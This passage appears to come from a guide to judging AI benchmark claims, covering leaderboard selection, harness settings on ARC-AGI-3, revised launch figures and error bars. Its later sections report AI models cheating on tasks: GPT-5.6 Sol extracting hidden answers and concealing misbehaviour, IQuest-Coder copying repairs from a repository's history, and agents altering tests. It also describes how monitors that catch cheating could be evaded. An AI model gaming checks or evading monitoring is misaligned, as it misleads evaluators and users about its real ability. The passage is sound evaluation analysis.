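Arena, as the platform is now called, replied that the two copies' margins overlap, so their scores do not really differ. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from this kind of noise. Arena itself estimates a bias of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the calculation above, that implies a standard error of about 5 points, which would be consistent with the experiment if the two copies had received far fewer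 than 3,000 votes each.

Arena has a stronger case against the larger numbers. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objects that these figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. It also says that actual variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

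Luck also has less effect on an Arena score as new users vote. For models whose makers tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the platform promised to mark the score as provisional until the model has 2,000 fresh votes. That may not be enough, because if the score pools all votes, adding 2,000 fresh ones to 3,000 old ones still leaves 60 percent of the bias.

A fixed benchmark, unlike a leaderboard based on votes, gets no new votes that could correct an inflated score. On 500 questions, a model that gets 80 percent right has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants could score up to about 3.6 points too high. The real excess would be smaller because variants of one model tend to miss the same questions, but it could still decide which of two close rivals ranks first.

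The platform also said in its defense that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this doesn't address the main problem, which is that companies can choose the highest-scoring model and leave the other scores unpublished. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting how many variants a company can test at once. If readers knew that a score was the best of 27, they could correct for the selection themselves.

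Companies that test more variants also see more of the requests that users type. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the platform's data. When they increased the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed items and uses a language model as its judge, so the gain with human voters may differ. (Much of the research team works at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.)

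The Llama 4 case also involved a simpler problem. In early April 2025, Meta's Maverick model rose to second place, but users did not find it as good as some models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* repeats TechCrunch's likely explanation that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", different from the one users could get. More votes for that version would not have made its score a better guide to the public version. Anyone judging a claim of general intelligence should therefore check that the system with the high score is the one the claim is about.

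### Private, dated and single-use tests

Keeping the questions secret is the obvious defence against leaks. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, has a public leaderboard but releases only sample questions that are not part of the test. However, outsiders then can't reproduce the results or look for errors in the answer key, which are common in difficult tests.

Test questions also become harder to keep secret as they are used, because testing a closed model requires sending them to the company that runs it. Zhang and colleagues did this with GSM1k, trusting the companies not to train on the questions, and kept some problems in reserve in case they did. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) notes that a benchmark can become partly contaminated within months of its creation. The study looked for leaks by comparing models whose training data ended at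 different times.

A test can be secret from the public but not from a company whose models it evaluates. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it. That doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but a company can benefit from seeing them in other ways, such as choosing the model variant that solves the most or training its models on similar mathematics.

An evaluator can test for such an advantage by comparing the problems OpenAI can see with those it can't. If its model scored 80 percent on the first group and 70 percent on the second, while rivals without access scored 60 percent on both, the difference would be suspicious. If the rivals also scored ten points lower on the second group, that group would probably be harder. The comparison needs many problems, though. With 50 hidden problems and a score of 70 percent, the margin of error is about 13 points either way,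 so only a large advantage would be clear.

Some benchmarks instead rely on recent questions, because a question written after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) describes LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which collect recently released questions and programming problems. But outsiders usually have to trust the company about when training ended, and a new question may closely resemble an old one. Difficulty can also vary between editions, so a fair comparison requires testing all the models on the same edition.

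A program can also generate a new version of each question for every test, so that a model can't get credit for a remembered answer. But Zhang and colleagues point out that such programs mostly change the numbers in the same problem, so they cover only a small part of the subject. The new versions also do little to reduce the effect of practice, since a model can be trained on that type of problem as thoroughly as before.

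Sarma and colleagues want funders to support all of these approaches in organisations outside the leading AI companies. Independence helps most with secret tests, because it separates the people who hold the questions from those who gain from a high score. It doesn't stop a company from submitting many variants, so the evaluator also has to record every attempt.

### How much of the progress is real

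Critics can cite a base model that falls from first place to last when its leaked answers are not counted, and drops of 13 to 16 points on slightly altered programming tasks. Defenders can cite the ImageNet experiment, where gains on the old test carried over fully to the new one, and the leading models' results on GSM1k.

Some recent evidence also supports the defenders. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind GSM1k, studied about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. They estimated how high models can score on six benchmarks for a given amount of training computation. That level barely changed over time on four of the six, but it kept rising in mathematics. They also found no clear evidence that contamination had inflated leading models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics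 exam.

If companies were steadily getting better at gaming every test, scores at equal computation should have risen on all six benchmarks. The rise in mathematics could come from better training methods or from more practice on mathematics problems, and it is hard to tell which from these data. Either would help with new problems of the same kind, so the rise is probably not just memorization. But it is not evidence that reasoning has improved generally.

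The two readings are compatible, because one is about whether systems have improved and the other is about how good they are now. Suppose an old model scores 40 percent on both a public test and a fresh copy, and a new model scores 90 percent on the public test and 80 percent on the copy. Forty of the 50 points of apparent progress are real. But if human experts average 85 percent on both versions, the new model has overtaken them only on the public test.

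## Checking how the score was produced

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. Both scores are correct, because a score describes a model together with its harness, its effort setting (how much the model reasons before it answers) and its budget of moves, time and money. Changing any of these can change the score as much as changing the model.

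### The games and the scoring rule

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games, which means sending the games to the companies' servers, and keeps another 55 fully private for a competition.

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each move, the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, and then sees the new grid. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key and see a block turn, guess that the block has to match a pattern in the corner, and plan the moves to make it match. According to the paper, this requires four abilities: exploration, modelling (working out the rules), goal-setting, and planning and execution.

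The score depends on how many moves the system needs compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. For each level,

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

where h is the human number of moves and a is the system's. A system that takes twice as many moves as the human baseline gets 25 percent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, level 1 is worth one-fifteenth of the game's score and level 5 is worth five-fifteenths. A system can't score more on a game than the weighted share of levels it completes, and the total is the average over all games.

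The same total can therefore come from very different performances. A system would score about 63 percent if it completed 63 percent of the games at human pace and made no progress in the rest, or if it completed every game with 26 percent more moves than the baseline.

To save money, ARC Prize stops a system that uses more than five times the typical human number of moves on a level. This can greatly lower the score of a system that starts slowly but would have played later levels well. Levels come in order, so a system stopped on level 2 also loses its chance at levels 3 to 5, which make up 80 percent of the score in a five-level game. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible because such a slow level would earn at most 4 percent anyway, but that reasoning covers only the level where the system was stopped.

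### Two settings that nearly tripled a score

Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8 percent on the semi-private games. OpenAI found this puzzling because the model had finished video games such as Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness.

Sol reasons in private text before it replies, and the harness deleted that text after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but without its earlier reasoning it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell only about 42 grids fit, and a single level can take 50 moves.

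OpenAI changed two settings. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the private text in the conversation from one move to the next. The second, compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning, as the original harness did. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

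This finding casts some doubt on earlier explanations of why models failed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined replays of two models that had scored below 0.5%. In one game, GPT-5.5 correctly described a mirror effect but then kept suggesting that the game might be Tetris, Frogger or Pong. ARC Prize concluded that the model had trouble condensing its observations into a theory. A model that loses its reasoning after every move might well behave like this, so the harness may have contributed to the failure. Lost reasoning is less likely to explain the failures of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently.

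The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3 percent with the 30.2 percent scored by Claude Opus 5, then the leader. The comparison can't show which model plays better, because the scores come from different harnesses and different games (the official leaderboard uses only the semi-private set). With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3 percent on one set and 7.8 percent on the other. It's also unclear which set is harder, since ARC Prize's 2026 paper describes the public games as easier and its later testing policy describes them as harder.

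### Astra's twelve scores

ARC Prize tested Astra with both kinds of harness. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the visible notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the features that a model's maker has designed for long conversations, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran each harness at six effort settings on the semi-private games:

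| Effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, Standard (thousand dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousand dollars) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |

The effort setting affects the score greatly with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. Astra scores 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Without its earlier reasoning, Astra apparently has to reason extensively at every move to compensate.

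Runs at higher effort also tend to cost less, probably because a model that works out a game sooner makes fewer moves, and each move requires resending the conversation. Even so, all twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

With the Standard harness, "none" scores twice as high as "low". ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but the reason may be that the harness discards a model's private reasoning and keeps its visible notes. A model set to "low" loses the thinking it does in private, whereas one set to "none" has no private reasoning and has to do any thinking in its notes. If that is right, "none" should produce much longer notes than "low", which anyone with the full logs could check. The high cost of the "none" run fits this explanation, but the "medium" run cost almost as much.

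### Which scores can be compared

A table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 99.9 percent for Astra next to 7.8 percent for Sol. According to a footnote, Astra ran with a harness that changes two settings. Part of the 92-point gap comes from that harness, though many readers will have taken it all as improvement from one model to the next. TNW makes this criticism in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admits that its own launch coverage had repeated the comparison.

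Both models were also tested through the shared interface. At maximum effort on the semi-private games, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol scored 7.8 percent. If ARC Prize made no important change to the harness between the two tests, the 55-point gap reflects a difference between the models.

The other fair comparison would use the Provider Adapter for both, but Sol has no published score with it on the semi-private games. The public games allow a rough guess, because there the two settings added 25 points to Sol's score and nearly tripled it. Adding 25 points to 7.8 gives about 33 percent, and tripling it gives about 23, so Astra would lead by 67 to 77 points. The mismatched comparison probably exaggerates the improvement by 15 to 25 points, but the improvement is very large with either harness.

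TNW's headline overstates the case in the other direction. With similar settings, Sol scored only 38.3 percent on the public games, so a score of 99.9 requires both the harness and a much better model.

The foundation's prize competition adds a third set of conditions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) separates the competition's entries, which run offline on a single graphics processor for nine hours, from commercial models, which run on their makers' servers without such limits. Because of these limits, a lower score in the competition may be more impressive than a higher score from a commercial model.

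### Which harness is the proper one

ARC Prize wants to measure the model's own intelligence, not the ingenuity of the people who built the software around it, called a harness. Its best evidence is an experiment in which researchers built harnesses for three public games and then tried them on the rest. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent. On another game, the model scored 0 with or without the harness. The harness contained human strategies that solved the first game but didn't help with the second. ARC Prize also argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games through the minimal interface, and that a shared interface allows fair comparisons between companies.

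OpenAI replies that every test measures a model together with its settings, and that the sensible settings to test are the ones people use. It trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool.

The Duke experiment is a good argument against harnesses that contain hints about the games, but not against retained reasoning, which contains none. Chollet accepted this distinction in July. The Decoder quotes him as allowing general settings available to every customer and ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark. He saw a possible parity problem when companies use different settings, but considered it acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

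A minimal interface also puts a model that thinks in private at a disadvantage to one that writes its thoughts into its replies. People who took the test kept their memories from one move to the next, so a harness that deletes a model's thinking imposes a handicap they didn't have. The Provider Adapter is therefore better for judging how well OpenAI's system learns new games. The Standard harness is better for testing whether a model can cope without its maker's support, and it is still the easiest way to compare companies.

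ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its software. A company can reasonably advertise that performance, but it is weak evidence of what the model could do alone.

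### Scaffolds and providers

Harnesses affect other benchmarks too. Epoch AI found that changing only the agent's harness, or scaffold, changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. That is larger than the gap between many competing models. The company MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

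The score can also depend on which company runs the model, since several firms may offer the same open model on their own servers. Epoch AI tested such models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and changed only the provider. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the spread was widest for GLM-4.6, which scored about 80 percent with some providers and below 40 with others. Some providers refused requests that came too fast, cut answers short or returned nothing. One ignored the effort setting, so a model did equally well at all three levels.

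Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it normally doesn't do, so the spread overstates the effect on its published scores. But an evaluator who didn't check for such failures could easily underestimate GLM-4.6's science knowledge by half. Provider problems were worst for new models, when public interest in their scores was greatest.

### Figures that changed after publication

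OpenAI changed several numbers in its Astra announcement on the day it appeared and afterwards. In a Fortune report, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page.

| Figure | First version | Later versions |
|---|---:|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2%, then 4.2% again |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4%, then 12.2% again |
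| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5%, then 83% again |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% |

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the scaffold and the run, and that it had corrected the numbers so that they would be its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to get higher scores. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI considered late changes normal because the settings often keep changing until just before a launch.

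Some of the changes helped competitors, and OpenAI soon reversed several of those that helped Astra, so inflation alone doesn't explain the changes. Two days after the launch, OpenAI's page again listed Fable 5.1's original score of 87.8 percent.

One revision does look like selection. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and the published page gave 99.9. Those are the adapter scores at "max" and "high" effort, respectively. The page states that its scores are the maximum at any effort, so OpenAI probably replaced the score at the highest effort with the best score from all six settings. The six scores average 98.3 percent, so the choice made little difference, but it could make a large one on a benchmark where scores vary more between settings.

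The change to Sol's ExploitBench score shows how a budget can affect a result. The test asks systems to exploit 20 recent security flaws in browser software. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the 5.5 percent score to a limit of 300 turns and states that Sol scored 11.5 percent at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. OpenAI gave Fortune a different explanation, saying that the 11.5 percent came from a reasoning level customers can't buy. The six-point difference amounts to about one of the 20 flaws.

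Chen wants companies to state what has changed in the assessment when they revise a score. Reuel and Hardy complained that Astra's system card, the technical document that accompanies the model, doesn't even give the number of items in the hallucination test. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know:

- the exact version of the model, and whether customers can use it
- which items the evaluator counted, and how it treated failed requests
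- the prompt, the tools, and what the model could remember between steps
- the effort setting, and whether the evaluator chose it before seeing the scores
- the limits on moves, time and text, and the cost
- the company whose servers ran the model
- the number of attempts, and how the evaluator combined them
- the method of grading, including any model that served as a judge
- the margin of error, and any changes since the score first appeared

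ARC Prize meets most of these demands, since it publishes its code, its costs and replays of the games. But its policy is to run each test only once, so a reader can't see how much a score would change if ARC Prize repeated the test.

### Error bars on small tests

If a system solves a share p of n independent problems, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath has 43 problems. A system that solves 42 of them scores 97.7 percent, with a standard error of 2.3 points. The usual 95 percent interval goes about two standard errors either way, which here would mean 93 to 102 percent. Since nobody can score 102 percent, a better method for scores near the maximum is the Wilson interval:

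$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

A system that misses one of 43 test problems may solve anywhere from about 88 to 99.6 percent of all similar problems.

Astra's published score of 97.6 percent fits 40 problems out of 41 slightly better than 42 out of 43. Claude Fable 5.1's score of 87.8 percent (36 out of 41) and Claude Opus 5's score of 73.2 percent (30 out of 41) also fit a total of 41. Fable's temporary fall of almost ten points was therefore a difference of four problems.

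Total scores are not enough to compare two models. If Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 had each faced a separate set of 41 problems, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be 8.6 points, and Fable's lead of 14.6 points could still be luck. But they faced the same problems, so an evaluator can ignore those that both solved or both missed. Suppose Fable solved six problems that Opus missed, and Opus solved none that Fable missed. If the models were equally good, each of those six would be equally likely to go to either model, and all six would go to the same model only about 3 percent of the time. If Fable instead solved twelve that Opus missed, and Opus solved six that Fable missed, the totals would be the same, but a split at least that uneven would happen by luck about 24 percent of the time. Evaluators should therefore publish results for each problem.

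The formula can also help check whether luck explains the odd result in Astra's table. Scores for a game lie between 0 and 1, so p(1 − p)/n is approximately the largest variance that an average over 55 games can have. The standard error of the difference between "none" and "low" is then at most about 8 points. The actual difference is 17.7 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation, though the strangest pair in a table is more likely to show a large difference by chance than a pair chosen in advance. The adapter's best score and its score at maximum effort differ by only 1.3 points, which is less than one game is worth and too small to be meaningful.

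Noise in benchmark scores can easily be mistaken for an effect of the test configuration. In Epoch AI's tests on GPQA-Diamond, one model scored between 74 and 80 percent with different prompts and sampling settings. With 198 questions, the standard error is about 3 points, and Epoch AI found that the differences were not statistically significant. It saw variation of the same size without changing the configuration. The Decoder nevertheless presents the differences as due to the configuration.

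### One attempt or several

Some scores give a system credit for a task if any of several attempts succeeds. For k attempts, the expected score is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right],$$

where p with the subscript i is the chance of solving task i in one attempt. This score can only stay the same or rise as k increases.

Astra's launch announcement gives one-attempt and four-attempt scores for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a system can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0 percent of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2 percent within four. Sol solved 55.9 percent in one attempt and 68.7 percent within four. Comparing Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's one-attempt score would overstate the one-attempt gap by 11 points.

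Comparing the two kinds of score also helps separate occasional failures from persistent ones. If Sol had a 55.9 percent chance on every task, four independent attempts would solve about 96 percent of them. It solved only 68.7 percent, so most of its failures were on tasks it kept failing. With three more attempts, Astra solved about 93 percent of the tasks it had missed the first time, while Sol solved only 29 percent. Astra's failures were mostly slips, while Sol seems to have lacked something the tasks required.

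A score for several attempts is fair when the user can easily tell which attempt succeeded, as when a program either runs or crashes. It is misleading for a legal opinion or a medical diagnosis, because the user would already need to know the answer to pick the right attempt. Taking the majority answer from many attempts avoids this problem, but it costs more and usually raises the score, so a company has to disclose it. Epoch AI notes that developers could inflate their GPQA scores this way, but when it compared the companies' scores with its own, it found no significant difference for any of the top models it tested.

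## Checking that the system did the task

An automatic scorer checks for a sign that usually accompanies success, such as passing software tests, a changed database entry or the right phrase in a reply. A capable system may produce that sign without doing the task, which is called specification gaming. Researchers at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety first noticed it when they gave AI agents freelance jobs. An agent might, for instance, fake a 3D rendering with an image generator, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

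Developers now train models partly by rewarding results that a program can check. A model that exploits a loophole in the check earns the same reward as one that does the task, so it can learn to exploit loopholes without any intent to deceive.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in 4 hours and another in 9, the task counts as a 6-hour task, because 6 is the square root of 4 × 9. The AI system then attempts each task several times,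 and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time for the task, t:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the system has a 40 percent chance of success on a 24-hour task and reaches an 80 percent chance only on tasks of about 1.2 hours. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the system can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

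When METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, the current version of the test, 31 of its 228 tasks were long enough to take a person eight hours or more. Only five of those 31 had measured human times, and METR used estimates for the rest.

METR (2026) later analyzed the method's weak points and found that about 80 percent of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. A task that METR lists at 12 hours could therefore take 3 hours or 48. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones also tend to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30 percent, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent.

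A few tasks can also change the result. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7 when METR's public tasks were left out, almost entirely because this removed the few public tasks in machine-learning research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. *How to game the METR plot* complains that 14 prompts "ruled AI discourse in 2025", and warns that developers could tune their models to the test, even inadvertently, because the topics of the tasks are public.

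### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested on the same harness. It defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task rules out. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

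| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The first figure is about a day and a half of work and the last is almost seven working weeks. They come from the same attempts by the same model. A little algebra shows what each rule assumes. Let a be the share of attempts that succeed honestly, c the share that cheat, and q the chance that the system would have succeeded in a cheating attempt if it had worked honestly. The success rate it deserves is

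$$a + qc.$$

Counting cheating attempts as failures assumes that the system would have failed all of them without cheating, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have succeeded in all of them. Leaving them out is right only if it would have succeeded at the same rate as in its honest attempts. Suppose a system makes ten attempts at long tasks, with four honest successes, two honest failures and four cheating attempts. The three rules give success rates of 40, 80 and 67 percent, respectively. The only way to find out how often the system would have succeeded without cheating is to close the loophole and run those tasks again.

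Converting success rates to hours makes the disagreement look even larger. If the slope β is 0.6, horizons of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours correspond to success rates of 50, 75 and 87 percent on an 11.3-hour task. The horizons therefore differ by a factor of 24, while the success rates differ by less than a factor of two. METR fits a new slope each time, so the actual rates will differ somewhat from these.

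METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The lowest one depends on how well reviewers detect cheating, since cheating they miss still counts as success. It also gives Sol no credit for tasks it could have done honestly. METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions could change the horizon without any change in the model's ability.

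The middle figure is based on no data from several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of its interval is more than five years of full-time work. The highest figure is at least nine times the length of any task in the test, because none takes a person more than 30 hours. METR already considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

The problem was smaller for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4. Smith's article *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, which is labelled as AI-generated, gives the model a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if gamed attempts count. If those figures are right, counting gamed attempts only about doubled the model's horizon.

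METR concluded from other evidence that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It relied partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company whose model it was evaluating. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

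*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. Expert graders can recognize that a plausible-looking design is useless, while an automatic check of its format would miss this. But they are slower than a program and can disagree.

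### What an audit of ten benchmarks found

In Sol's case, a system exploited its tests, but some scorers are so lenient that a system can pass without trying. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for benchmarks that test agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The researchers based the checklist on a review of 17 popular benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience.

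The checklist has three parts. The first covers whether a system can complete a task if and only if it has the ability in question. The second covers whether a pass means the system completed the task, and the third covers how openly the designers report the benchmark's limits. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks, then ran experiments to confirm the faults and measure their effects. Seven benchmarks failed the first part, seven failed the second, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting.

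The table gives some of the faults they measured, along with one in CVE-Bench, a security test that they examined separately.

| Benchmark | Subject | Fault | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---:|
| tau-bench, airline part | Customer service | Doing nothing counts as handling an impossible request | 38 too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | Agents can alter the tests | up to 100 too high |
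| KernelBench | Code for graphics chips | Tests vary the inputs too little | about 31 too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome part | Using a web browser | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 too low |
| CVE-Bench | Attacks on flawed websites | A log entry counts as a working attack | 32.5 too high |

In tau-bench, a customer may ask an airline agent to change a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The agent should look up the rules and refuse. The scorer checks only that the booking is unchanged, so an agent that returns empty replies also passes. Such requests make up 38 percent of the airline tasks, so that agent scored 38 percent. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35 percent.

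An airline score of 60 percent is therefore hard to interpret. If the system passed all the impossible requests by default, it solved only 22 of every 62 tasks that required action, or 35 percent. If it failed them all, it solved 60 of every 62, or 97 percent.

The figures in the table measure different things. Those for tau-bench and SWE-Lancer are the most an agent could gain from the fault, and they don't show that any leading system gained that much. The KernelBench figure comes from rechecking code that an AI system had written, and the OSWorld figure is what one leading agent lost because websites had changed. Designers may have repaired some of these benchmarks since 2025. The audit is a strong reason to ask how a scorer works, but nobody can correct a current score by subtracting 38 or 31 points from it.

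### IQuest-Coder before and after correction

In early 2026, the coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which systems repair real software. A developer known as Xeophon then found that the test environment contained each project's complete history, including changes made after the fault was reported. According to The Decoder, the model read the existing repairs in that history instead of working them out.

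When the model's makers reran the test in the official environment, their score fell from 81.4 to 76.2 percent, or from 407 to 381 of the 500 tasks, according to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, which attributes the error to outdated software images. The new score was well below the best result at the time, 80.9 percent, which the original score would have slightly exceeded.

The loss of 26 passes doesn't show how often the model looked up a repair, because it may have copied the solutions to a hundred tasks and been able to solve most of them anyway. The rerun gives a much better estimate of its ability than counting every copied repair as a failure would, although the makers reported the corrected score themselves. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI prevents the problem in its own tests by deleting any project history that postdates the original report and blocking internet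 access.

### What a judge should ask for

The most direct evidence is a transcript, the record of what the system did at each step. When METR measures time horizons, it uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious attempts, and several people then review them. A judge should also ask whether anyone read a random sample of the unflagged passes. If reviewers read 60 of those and find no cheating, the rate of cheating among all unflagged passes is probably below 5 percent.

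That assumes reviewers can recognise cheating when they see it. METR observed Sol concealing misbehaviour, and had access to the model's raw reasoning, which outsiders usually lack. METR also warns that future models that misbehave less openly may have learned to avoid detection. Transcripts that show no cheating are therefore weaker evidence when the model's developers have trained it against the same kind of monitoring.

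Evaluators can rely less on reading transcripts if they include deliberately impossible tasks. If no honest solution can satisfy the scorer, every pass is due to either gaming or a fault in the scorer. A system that passes 6 of 50 such tasks has a problem that doesn't show in its score on the other tasks, though it may cheat less often when an honest solution exists. If the right response is to refuse, the scorer has to require a refusal with the correct reason, or it will have the same flaw as tau-bench.

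Evaluators should also publish the score of an agent that does nothing, next to the human baseline. This takes almost no work and would have exposed the fault in tau-bench immediately. An agent that lists every possible answer is a useful second baseline, because it scored 40 percent on the airline tasks. Unusually consistent success is also worth investigating. Zhu and colleagues found a second fault in CVE-Bench because agents kept succeeding at one kind of attack, and fixing the fault lowered success rates by 10 percent.

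The rule for counting cheating must be set before anyone sees the results, since Sol's horizon shows how much a company could gain by choosing the rule afterwards. The system must also be told what the task forbids. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes manage a model's tendency to cheat. A judge should therefore ask for the exact instructions, and for the results under every rule if the choice of rule changes them a lot.

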